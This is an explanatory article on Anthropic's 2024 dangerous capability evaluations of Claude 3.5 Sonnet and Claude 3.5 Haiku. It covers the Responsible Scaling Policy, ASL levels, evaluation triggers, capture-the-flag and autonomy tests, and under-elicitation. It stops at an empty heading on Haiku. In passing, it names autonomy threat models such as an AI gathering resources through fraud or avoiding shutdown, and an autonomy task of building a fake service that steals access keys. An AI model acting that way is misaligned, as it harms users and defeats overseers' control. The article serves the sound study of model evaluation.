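# Dangerous capability findings for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024)

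## Which models are these, and what did ASL-2 mean in 2024?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku are large language models that Anthropic, an American AI company, released in 2024. Around each release, the company ran dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could carry out long technical tasks on its own. Anthropic released the models under the lighter of two sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and explained why in two short supplements to an older document. Two government institutes and a nonprofit also tested the Sonnet models.

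### The models and their names

Anthropic sells its models in tiers. Haiku is the small, fast tier, Sonnet is the middle one, and Opus is the largest. The Claude 3 family of March 2024 had one of each. On 20 June 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said beat Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of tests, with the speed and cost of a mid-tier model. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced two more models. The upgraded Sonnet was available the same day and could also operate a computer from screenshots. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Haiku for later that month.

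The upgraded Sonnet kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic labelled it "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" in its tables. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes, used "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (old)" in their joint test report of 19 November. They dated the new model to 22 October on one page and 10 October on the next; 22 October is correct. The names June Sonnet and upgraded Sonnet avoid the confusion.

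The scores below come from Anthropic's October *Model Card Addendum*. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real, reported problems in open-source software, and Anthropic's internal coding evaluation is similar.

| | Claude 3 Opus | June Sonnet | Upgraded Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 22 October 2024 |
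| Identifier for developers | claude-3-opus-20240229 | claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | claude-3-5-haiku-20241022 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| Internal coding evaluation | 38% | 64% | 78% | 74% |

The upgraded Sonnet has the best score in every row. Haiku scored lower than Claude 3 Opus on science but higher than the June Sonnet on coding, the skill Anthropic used to judge autonomy.

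According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired both Sonnets from its own platforms on 28 October 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 February 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's later GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during testing, these later models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

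### Model cards and addenda

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, limitations, testing and intended uses. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the card for the models released in March 2024, covers training data, intended and prohibited uses, security, benchmark scores and assessments of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic published an addendum for June Sonnet, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (the June addendum), rather than a new model card, explaining that the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". The June addendum is eight pages long, with one page on safety. In the October addendum, which is fourteen pages long including references, Anthropic likewise introduced the upgraded Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku as new members of the Claude 3 family.

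June Sonnet was the most capable model Anthropic had released, ahead of Claude 3 Opus on every reasoning, coding and question-answering benchmark in the addendum, so "evolution" describes its lineage better than its capability. Still, Anthropic judged that none of the three models had advanced enough to trigger the full round of evaluations in its safety policy.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

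That policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It ties the safeguards a model needs to the dangerous capabilities the model shows. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind. The policy covers only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) describes as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

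Anthropic rewrote the policy between the two Sonnet releases. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and applied to the June 2024 release. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before the upgraded Sonnet came out.

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose such a risk. Such a model might provide information about weapons that was already available through a search engine, or information that a search engine could not provide, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its main model of 2023, at ASL-2 and thought other companies' leading models probably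 belonged there too.

A model reached ASL-3 if it could either substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible, or show early signs of replicating itself autonomously. Anthropic defined those early signs as passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The placeholder tasks in the policy included writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines and adding a feature to Flask, a widely used web framework.

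This definition was stricter than it first looks, in two ways. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one. It also classed a model as ASL-3 if someone who stole a copy could bring out the capability with further training at less than 1% of the original training cost, even if the model reliably refused beforehand.

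The ASL-3 safeguards were much more demanding than those for ASL-2. For ASL-2, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) against opportunistic attackers. It also had to publish model cards for "significant new models", enforce a usage policy, train models to refuse harmful requests, run automated detection of misuse and give users a way to report problems. For ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. World-class experts also had to attack the deployed system, probably for many dozens of hours per subject, and fail to extract anything that would significantly enable a catastrophe. An ASL-3 finding in 2024 could therefore have delayed a release, and Anthropic, which was responsible for making the finding, stood to lose from the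 delay.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, the term changed its meaning. An ASL now referred to a set of safeguards and no longer to a model. The ASL-2 Standard was the default for everything Anthropic made, and a model moved to stronger safeguards when it reached a "Capability Threshold", or when Anthropic could not show that it was far enough below one. There were two thresholds:

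- For weapons, the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The comparison was with the online resources of 2023.
- For AI research, the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress.

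Version 2.0 turned the old self-replication test into a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks alone would be studied more closely, but would not automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed as a capability under "ongoing assessment", so no cyber result automatically led to ASL-3.

The two verdicts on the Sonnets therefore differ slightly. In June Anthropic classified the model itself as ASL-2, "indicating that it does not pose risk of catastrophic harm". In October it found that the ASL-2 Standard remained appropriate for the upgraded model, meaning that it judged the existing protections to be still enough. The levels have since become less central, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has its notes on ASLs in an appendix.

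### What the tests look like

Anthropic tested the models in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber, and autonomy. Some of the CBRN tests were automated, with a program marking the model's answers to questions. A biology question might describe a failed laboratory procedure and ask what to change. Anthropic also measured how much a model improved non-experts' performance on CBRN-related tasks. A standard way to do this, which Anthropic sketched in version 1.0 of the RSP, is to split people of similar expertise into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare their performance.

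The usual test of cyber capability is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Testers build a deliberately vulnerable system and hide a "flag" in it, usually a random string of characters. The model works in a sealed-off virtual machine where it can type commands and run programs, and it succeeds if it reports the right string. Its instructions may be no more than the target's address and a request to find the flag. It might have to forge a security certificate or break out of a restricted part of the file system. Marking is easy to automate because the string is either right or wrong. A weakness is that a model's training data may include solutions to public challenges, which is one reason US AISI and UK AISI used privately written challenges alongside public ones.

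Autonomy is harder to test directly, so in both addenda Anthropic used software engineering as a stand-in. The model receives code and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It searches and edits files, runs the code and corrects its own mistakes, and the testers check its work against predefined tests. The reasoning is that a model that can't do this work on its own is unlikely to manage more dangerous tasks on its own.

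Many of the scores in this field take the form Pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose testers set five challenges and allow ten attempts at each. The model solves one challenge all ten times, another six times and another once, and never solves the remaining two. Over all fifty attempts its success rate is 34%, since 17 succeeded. Its Pass@10 is 60%, because three of the five challenges fell at least once. (There is also a reverse measure, pass^k, which counts only tasks solved on every attempt. With k at ten, it would be 20% here.)

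A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten. Pass@10 and Pass@1 scores are therefore not comparable. For dangerous capabilities, it often makes sense to allow several attempts, because an attacker who can check whether an exploit worked can try again. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model to succeed far more often.

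A score also depends on how hard the testers worked to get the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, further training, tools such as a code interpreter, and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model take a series of steps. Before its biology tests, for example, US AISI read logs of trial runs, identified common errors in how the model used its tools, and adjusted the setup. Without such work, a low score may reflect a poor test rather than the model's limits.

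A related problem is that a model may fail a test of weapons knowledge because it refuses to answer, even though it has the knowledge. Someone who stole the weights or wrote a clever enough prompt could still get that knowledge out. Anthropic trains its commercial models to decline harmful requests, and June Sonnet declined 96.4% of the toxic prompts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Developers therefore like to test a helpful-only model, a version trained without the refusals. For June Sonnet, Anthropic used unspecified internal techniques to get answers without refusals and estimated from them how a helpful-only version would have done. It acknowledged that the estimate might be too low, since a model with safety training may hedge even when it answers.

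### The outside evaluators

UK AISI, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. US AISI, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the American federal measurement agency), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. UK AISI tested a near-final version of June Sonnet and shared its results with US AISI. The two then tested the upgraded Sonnet together before its release. Their joint test report does not cover Claude 3.5 Haiku.

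METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, examined both Sonnets. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it had advised Anthropic on version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), including the self-replication tasks that marked the threshold for ASL-3.

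## Why did neither release go through the full evaluation protocol?

Anthropic's stated reason for June Sonnet was that the model had not advanced far enough beyond Claude 3 Opus, the last model it had put through the full protocol. The RSP called for the full set of dangerous capability tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods), and Anthropic wrote in the June addendum that June Sonnet fell short of that rise.

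In its October addendum, Anthropic wrote that the upgraded Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol", but gave no reason. It also described "comprehensive safety evaluations" of the upgraded Sonnet, and testing of both models "in accordance with" the RSP. These statements are compatible but easy to misread, because "comprehensive assessment" was the new policy's name for the full protocol.

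### The full protocol on Claude 3 Opus

The *Claude 3 Model Card*, which the two addenda supplement, describes the full protocol. Anthropic set warning levels in advance and tested a version of Opus that refused less often, in several rounds that began before training had finished.

For autonomy, Opus attempted five tasks, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's developer service that steals customers' access keys. It failed at least three, which kept it below the policy's 50% mark. For biology, the test would have raised a warning if the model had improved non-experts' accuracy by more than 25% compared with using only Google. Anthropic believed the gain it found was minor. For cyber, Opus scored 30% on one vulnerability-finding task, but it needed substantial hints, and the transcripts did not concern Anthropic's expert advisers.

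Anthropic called the Opus evaluation its "first full test" of the process and suspected that it had not brought out the model's full ability in biology. This matters for the later models because skipping the protocol for a somewhat stronger model is reasonable only if the last full test left a reliable safety margin.

### Effective compute

Developers measure training computation by counting arithmetic operations. The count alone is a poor guide to progress, since a better training method can produce an equally good model with fewer operations. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic therefore defined effective compute as roughly the computation needed to train the model without any improvements in technique.

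In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 100 units of computation and tests it fully. It then trains a second model with 200 units, using methods that are 1.5 times as efficient. The second model's effective compute is 200 × 1.5 = 300 units, or 3x the first model's, which is below 4x, so no full test is due. If a third model's effective compute is 1.5 times the second's, the total is 4.5x the first model's and a full test is due, because each model is compared with the last one fully tested, not the last one released.

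Nobody can observe the 1.5 directly, so the developer infers it from performance. One measure is cross-entropy loss, which captures how badly a model predicts unseen text and falls fairly smoothly as computation grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each doubling of computation under the old methods lowers the loss by 0.05. A new model with a loss 0.08 lower has gained the equivalent of 1.6 doublings, or about 3x the computation (2^1.6 ≈ 3). To reach 4x, it would need a loss 0.10 lower.

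Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold rise in effective compute to stay within a safety margin. It aimed to set its warning levels low enough that a model would need about six times more effective compute to go from the warning level to real danger. Testing at every fourfold rise meant a model could overshoot a warning level by at most 4x before the next test.

Anthropic did not publish effective compute figures for June Sonnet, the upgraded Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku, or the training compute or losses that others would need to estimate them. June Sonnet could have been at 1.5x or 3.9x, and outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's statement that it was below 4x.

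### The time trigger

Both versions of the RSP also required a full evaluation after a set time, a second trigger that Anthropic mentioned in neither addendum. They did so because better fine-tuning (the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and better tools can make a model more capable without a new large training run. Anthropic doubled the set time in version 2.0.

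| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, 15 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Every 4x rise in effective compute, including partway through training | A rise of 4x or more since the last comprehensive assessment |
| Time trigger | Every three months | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |
| Discretion | None stated | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may order an assessment |
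| Safety margin | Aim of 6x | No fixed figure |

In both versions, either trigger alone was enough. In version 2.0, Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much the improvements added.

In June, Anthropic described its testing of June Sonnet as worthwhile "even if not formally required by our RSP", citing only the 4x rule. The time trigger casts doubt on that statement. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on 20 May, described Anthropic's practice as re-testing its most capable model every three months, and called the Opus evaluations its most recent. Anthropic had finished testing Opus before releasing it in March, so another round was due by the end of June at the latest, whatever June Sonnet's effective compute. It could have met the three-month rule by re-testing Opus, but from 20 June its most capable model was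 June Sonnet.

Whether the October release met the six-month trigger depends on which earlier model the six months are counted from. If the count starts with Opus, a comprehensive assessment was due, because more than six months had passed by 22 October even counting from the last day of March. If it starts with the June Sonnet, only about four months had passed.

The October release may have met the time trigger, but Anthropic's published documents leave unclear whether the June tests restarted the count. On 15 October Anthropic listed Opus and June Sonnet together as its "past capability assessments", which suggests that they did. But Anthropic had written in the June addendum that Opus, unlike June Sonnet, had gone through the full protocol, which suggests that they did not. The company presumably counted from June or later, since otherwise its statement that the new models triggered nothing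 would be wrong.

### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

When it revised the policy, Anthropic also reported on its first review of its own compliance. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) acknowledges a small number of instances in which the company fell short of the policy's full requirements. On a separate page of policy updates, Anthropic gave four:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended. It used the extra days to improve elicitation.
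- In the same round it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy with other tasks. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required a formal amendment.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. Its examples were chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best.
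- In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the 6x safety margin. It had no technique that could predict such a margin with confidence, and relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It did not name the model or the dates of the "most recent" round. It had based the Opus autonomy tests on the placeholder tasks, so the round that replaced those tasks was probably later, either June Sonnet's or one that Anthropic never announced. If it was June Sonnet's, Anthropic was treating the June Sonnet tests as its three-month evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with calling them "not formally required".

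Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, stopped naming specific tests in the policy, and dropped the 6x figure. For the fourth lapse, in elicitation, it promised to do better at the original task by tracking the gaps systematically. It argued for the longer interval on the grounds that a three-month schedule had led teams to run evaluations often when they could have been improving them. That is plausible, since the late round was delayed because the team was improving it.

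*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the new schedule weaker than the old one. It objects in particular that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed but did not define the word. If Anthropic checked at five and a half months and next at seven and a half, a full assessment would start late without breaking any rule. The author thought six months was acceptable for the models of the time, but worried more about later ones, for which a clean result from several months earlier would offer little reassurance. A commenter suggested that the old rule set when evaluations had to finish, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, and that the new one set when they had to start.

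The lapse in elicitation was more serious than the three days. Anthropic wrote that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* contrasts this with Anthropic's May 2024 report on Opus, in which the evaluators expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's evaluations, replied in the comments that there had been "significant under-elicitation". But this person argued that Opus had scored so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have brought it up to them, and the critic agreed. The verdict on Opus was therefore probably right, but the size of its margin below the thresholds was less certain, and the decision not to repeat the protocol for stronger models depended on that margin.

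### Does a 4x rule catch the right models?

The June release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a hard case for the rule because it stayed under the 4x threshold despite a large gain in coding. It solved 64% of the problems on Anthropic's internal coding test, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus. That 26-point gain was larger than the 17-point gap between Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 21%, and Opus. Anthropic also used coding as its proxy for autonomy. By October, the upgraded Sonnet had roughly doubled Opus's score, and according to Anthropic it had not triggered the full protocol either.

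A modest general improvement can become a large jump on long tasks. Fixing a bug, for example, takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 98% per step, it completes the task about 67% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real models can go back and correct their mistakes.

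Fine-tuning is another possible cause. In version 2.0, Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of the pretrained model, before fine-tuning. A model could therefore learn a lot about software engineering during fine-tuning without its effective compute rising, and only the time-based trigger would eventually require a full evaluation. In June Anthropic described the gains in risky areas as consistent with "incremental training and elicitation techniques", which fits this explanation, though it did not say how much each contributed.

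Effective compute is expressed as an amount of computation, but Anthropic infers it from a model's performance, so it does reflect what the model can do. It may reflect the wrong abilities, though, because average performance over a large body of text can improve slowly while the ability to finish a particular kind of job improves quickly. In version 2.0 Anthropic planned to reduce this problem by tracking data related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, though it called the method an open research question and left itself free to replace the metric. A more direct rule would require a full evaluation whenever a model's score on selected tests rises by a set amount. Anthropic's later practice has moved in that direction. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic uses test results to compare the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that Sonnet 5.5 is less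 capable on most of the tests.

The 4x rule only determines whether a model is examined closely, so it should favour examination when there is doubt, and it did not do so for June Sonnet. The main argument in the rule's favour is that a jump in coding does not imply a jump in every capability. June Sonnet's lead over Opus on graduate-level science questions was nine points, much smaller than its lead in coding, and neither score measures knowledge of weapons.

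### Testing without a trigger

Anthropic says it tested both releases anyway. Its June addendum gave two reasons for testing June Sonnet before release. First, the science of evaluation was still young, so regular practice would improve the methods in time for more capable models. Second, Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to governments, which it described as promises to do targeted testing before any major model release. It cited the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024. In October 2024, it repeated that it would test all frontier models regularly but did not cite the three commitments again.

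This answers much of the objection, because if Anthropic tests every major model, it will still test one that the trigger misses. It also tested the upgraded Sonnet, which had a higher coding score.

The trigger also determined whether Anthropic had to meet the requirements that version 2.0 set for a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe, test models without safety training, try to match the resources of a realistic attacker, and forecast how much capability further training might add. It then had to argue in a Capability Report that the model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would base their decision on that report and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic would publish a summary when it released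 the model.

For a model below the triggers, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary", and none of these requirements applied. The voluntary commitments, as Anthropic described them, called for targeted testing but set no standard for how thorough it had to be. Anthropic was therefore free to decide how thoroughly to test the upgraded Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and how much of the results to publish.

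## What did the addenda report, and why did each model stay at ASL-2?

Anthropic reported that both Sonnets were more capable than their predecessors in areas that matter for catastrophic risk, but that neither was capable enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. In June, it based this conclusion on a comparison of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with limits it had set before testing. In October, it gave an overall judgement of the upgraded Sonnet without mentioning any such limits. It published no separate conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

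Anthropic described most of the results in words and gave no scores from its CBRN or cyber tests in either addendum. It did publish scores on coding and customer service benchmarks, which are relevant to autonomy.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

For June Sonnet, Anthropic ran automated tests of CBRN knowledge and measured how much the model improved non-experts' performance. Since testing Opus, it had refined its threat models (its accounts of who might misuse a model and how) and designed new tests. It summarized the CBRN, cyber and autonomy results in one sentence, reporting an increase in capabilities "in risk-relevant areas" over Opus. It did not break the increase down by area, so the increase could have been mostly in coding, with little change in biology, or similar in all three areas.

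In October Anthropic ran both kinds of test again. It also set new baselines and added manual red-teaming, in which people question the model by hand and try to get dangerous help out of it. The baselines were presumably the scores of people working without the model, and the measured benefit of a model depends on them. Suppose non-experts answer 30% of a set of questions correctly with a search engine, and 42% when they have the model as well. The gain is 12 points. If a more diligent group manages 38% with the search engine alone, the gain falls to four points, though the model is the same. (These figures are invented.)

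The upgraded Sonnet improved on tests of both knowledge and skills. Gains in skills are more worrying than gains in knowledge, because people can already look up facts with a search engine, but a search engine is a poor substitute for an experienced colleague.

Anthropic did not report how the non-experts performed, which is the closest measure of what the weapons threshold in version 2.0 of the RSP covers. For Opus, Anthropic had at least called the gain minor.

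The October verdict could still be right despite the higher scores, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice, and a model that recalls more facts may not help much with those. But Anthropic did not make that argument in the addendum, which gives only the conclusion and the direction in which the scores moved, with no reasoning to connect them.

### Cyber

Anthropic used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) in both rounds. In June Anthropic described them as tests of vulnerability discovery and exploit development, which means finding a flaw in a system and then writing code that takes advantage of it. In October Anthropic named five categories of challenge:

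- "Pwn" challenges, in which the model takes control of a running program, often through an error in how the program handles memory.
- Reverse engineering, in which it works out what a program does without seeing the source code.
- Cryptography, in which it breaks a weak or badly used cipher.
- Web challenges, in which it exploits a flaw in a website.
- Network security, in which it analyses or attacks systems through the connections between them.

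Anthropic reported that the upgraded Sonnet had improved at "certain types" of challenge. That wording suggests that it improved at only some of the five types, but Anthropic did not say which. The types affect how seriously to take the gain, because pwn and web challenges resemble real break-ins more closely than many cryptography puzzles do.

CTFs also cover only part of the risk. Anthropic's concern in version 2.0 of the RSP was models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples were finding chains of previously unknown flaws, developing complex malware, and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. In a typical CTF, the target is small and nobody is defending it. A model that solves the easy challenges may still be far from managing a large intrusion, though one that fails the harder challenges is unlikely to manage it.

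In June Anthropic set a numerical limit for cyber, as it did for the other two areas. In version 2.0 of the policy, it set no cyber threshold and promised only to consult experts and run tests before or after release. Anthropic therefore did not measure the cyber results against a published standard when it concluded in October that none required ASL-3 safeguards.

### Autonomy and the coding scores

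To assess autonomy, Anthropic tested software engineering in both rounds. It described the June tests as similar to its internal coding evaluation. Its example of an October task was submitting a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) that passes the required tests. It reported only that the upgraded Sonnet had become more proficient, though it published scores on related benchmarks elsewhere in the October addendum.

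| | Upgraded Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | June Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding evaluation | 78% | 74% | 64% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.0% | 40.6% | 33.4% | 22.2% |
| TAU-bench, retail | 69.2% | 51.0% | 62.6% | 45.1% |
| TAU-bench, airline | 46.0% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 34.5% |

Anthropic built the internal evaluation from real pull requests to open-source projects. A change usually involves three or four files but sometimes as many as twenty. The model can't access the internet or see the project's tests, and it succeeds only if its finished code passes all of them. SWE-bench Verified works the same way, using popular Python projects.

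TAU-bench tests the model as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, where it has to talk to a simulated customer, use the company's software and follow its rules. Haiku beat June Sonnet on both coding tests but scored lower on both parts of TAU-bench, and on the airline cases it also scored nearly 12 points below Opus. Its skill at coding did not carry over fully to another job that takes many steps.

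The table gives TAU-bench results for one attempt per case. Anthropic also reported how often each model solved the same case on every attempt, for up to eight attempts, and the upgraded Sonnet led throughout. This consistency matters for a model that works unsupervised. If the upgraded Sonnet had the same 69.2% chance of solving each retail case, and each attempt were independent, it would solve a given case eight times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.692^8). The true average would be higher, because cases differ in difficulty and the model would solve the easy ones almost every time.

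The upgraded Sonnet scored a record 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of the 45.2% that led the public ranking on the day of release. Anthropic believed that purpose-built scaffolding and prompting could raise the score further.

### Why coding stood in for autonomy

Version 2.0 of the RSP explains most clearly that Anthropic considered falling short of its checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks enough to rule out the AI research threshold. A model that cannot complete such tasks alone is not able to do all of a researcher's work. Anthropic also saw these tasks as a step towards other worrying abilities, such as autonomous replication.

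If a model fails the software tasks, Anthropic can rule out the more dangerous ability, but passing doesn't show that the model has it. In that case, the policy required Anthropic to test for the ability directly. Starting with coding is also practical because real software projects supply plenty of tasks, programs can mark the answers, and testers don't have to build a scenario in which a model does something dangerous.

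A coding test can rule out less as models get better at coding, which is where these models improved most. June Sonnet scored 64% on the internal coding evaluation, above the 50% mark for ASL-3 in version 1.0 of the RSP, which applied in June. It would have reached ASL-3 if that evaluation had been the official test and each problem had taken an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic reported that the model passed no threshold, so presumably either the official autonomy test was harder than the coding evaluation or the limit was higher than 50%.

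The harder test is the more likely explanation. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic defended the tasks that replaced the placeholder ones as a stronger assessment of the two-to-eight-hour benchmark. A year after the October release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a test for the same benchmark that used only the hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and set the limit at 50%. The upgraded Sonnet's 49.0% isn't directly comparable with that limit, because it comes from the full set, which includes easier problems. The model would probably have scored lower on the hard ones alone.

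This method doesn't test several abilities relevant to autonomy. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could accumulate resources (for example through fraud), find its way around computer systems, carry out a coherent strategy, and survive in the real world while avoiding shutdown. The coding problems have a clear description and a definite end point, and no one is trying to stop the model. They also don't require the model to decide which experiment is worth running, as research does.

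The coding test is still a good check for automated AI research, which is impossible without programming. A low score is little reassurance about fraud, though, because a model could persuade people to send it money without being able to finish a long programming task.

### How Anthropic decided in June

Anthropic set out its procedure for June Sonnet in some detail:

1. Before testing, it chose a numerical "threshold of concern" for each area. A score above the threshold would be a conservative sign that the model was getting close to ASL-3, so a model could pass one and still belong at ASL-2.
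2. It ran the tests and made two allowances for the model's refusals.
3. It compared the results with the thresholds.
4. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic planned to convene a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of its evaluations and outside experts. The council would have decided whether the model was close enough to ASL-3 to justify more intensive tests or stronger protections.

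June Sonnet passed none of the thresholds, so the process ended at the third step and Anthropic classified the model as ASL-2.

Setting thresholds beforehand is good practice because it stops a developer from seeing a high score and then raising the threshold. But Anthropic published neither the thresholds nor the scores, so outsiders could not tell whether a model was narrowly or far below them. Another weakness was that exceeding a threshold would have led only to a discussion by the council, with no automatic consequence. Discussion is useful because one test can be misleading and experts may see why, but two of the three groups on the council came from Anthropic, whose release was at stake.

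The allowances for refusals address different problems. Anthropic first measured how often June Sonnet refused on various topics, and found that it refused ASL-3-type harmful queries often enough to be much less useful for clearly harmful purposes. This is mainly evidence of how well safeguards protected the released product. It also suggests that refusals may be lowering the test scores, but it doesn't measure the model's underlying knowledge.

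Anthropic's estimate of how a helpful-only version would have scored comes closer to answering that, though Anthropic admitted that hedged answers might have made the estimate too low. For example, a model with safety training that is asked for the temperature at which a reaction works might give a broad range and advise the user to consult a specialist. A grader would give that answer little credit, while a helpful-only model with the same knowledge might state the temperature.

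Errors of this kind make a finding of ASL-2 more likely. So does weak elicitation, one of the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic said then that the missing techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance, but that its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. If the lapse affected June Sonnet, the June scores could have been too low for two separate reasons, which would be a serious problem only if the model's margin below the thresholds was narrow.

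### What changed in the October verdict

In the October addendum, Anthropic wrote that it had used improved threat models, new techniques and stronger elicitation. It didn't mention thresholds of concern, a council or an allowance for refusals. It may have used all three again without saying so, particularly as it had described them in June. But the October addendum, the only one to cover the more capable model, gives less detail about how Anthropic reached its decision.

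The wording of the verdicts reflects this. June Sonnet "did not exceed our safety thresholds", which anyone with the scores and the thresholds could check. The upgraded Sonnet "did not demonstrate capabilities requiring ASL-3 safeguards and security in any domain", and Anthropic judged that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards "at this time". To check that, a reader would need the test results and would also have to agree with Anthropic about which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The qualification "at this time" is sensible because better tools and prompting can make a released model more capable.

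Anthropic's explanation of the gains also changed slightly. In June it attributed them to "incremental" training and elicitation techniques, and in October to "improvements in training and elicitation". Dropping "incremental" may have been only a wording edit.

Anthropic also mixed the new and old meanings of an ASL in October. It said in the launch post that the ASL-2 Standard "remains appropriate for this model", but in a companion post about computer use it said that the model "remains at AI Safety Level 2". Under either meaning, the upgraded Sonnet launched with the protections Anthropic already had.

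The ASL-2 verdict on the Sonnets is plausible, but the addenda alone do not establish it. The best support in Anthropic's published results is indirect. Opus stayed at ASL-2 after the full protocol, and the later Sonnets were only moderately better than Opus at graduate-level science. The same comparison does not support the verdict for autonomy, because the Sonnets' coding scores rose much more than their science scores.

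### Claude 3.5 Haiku

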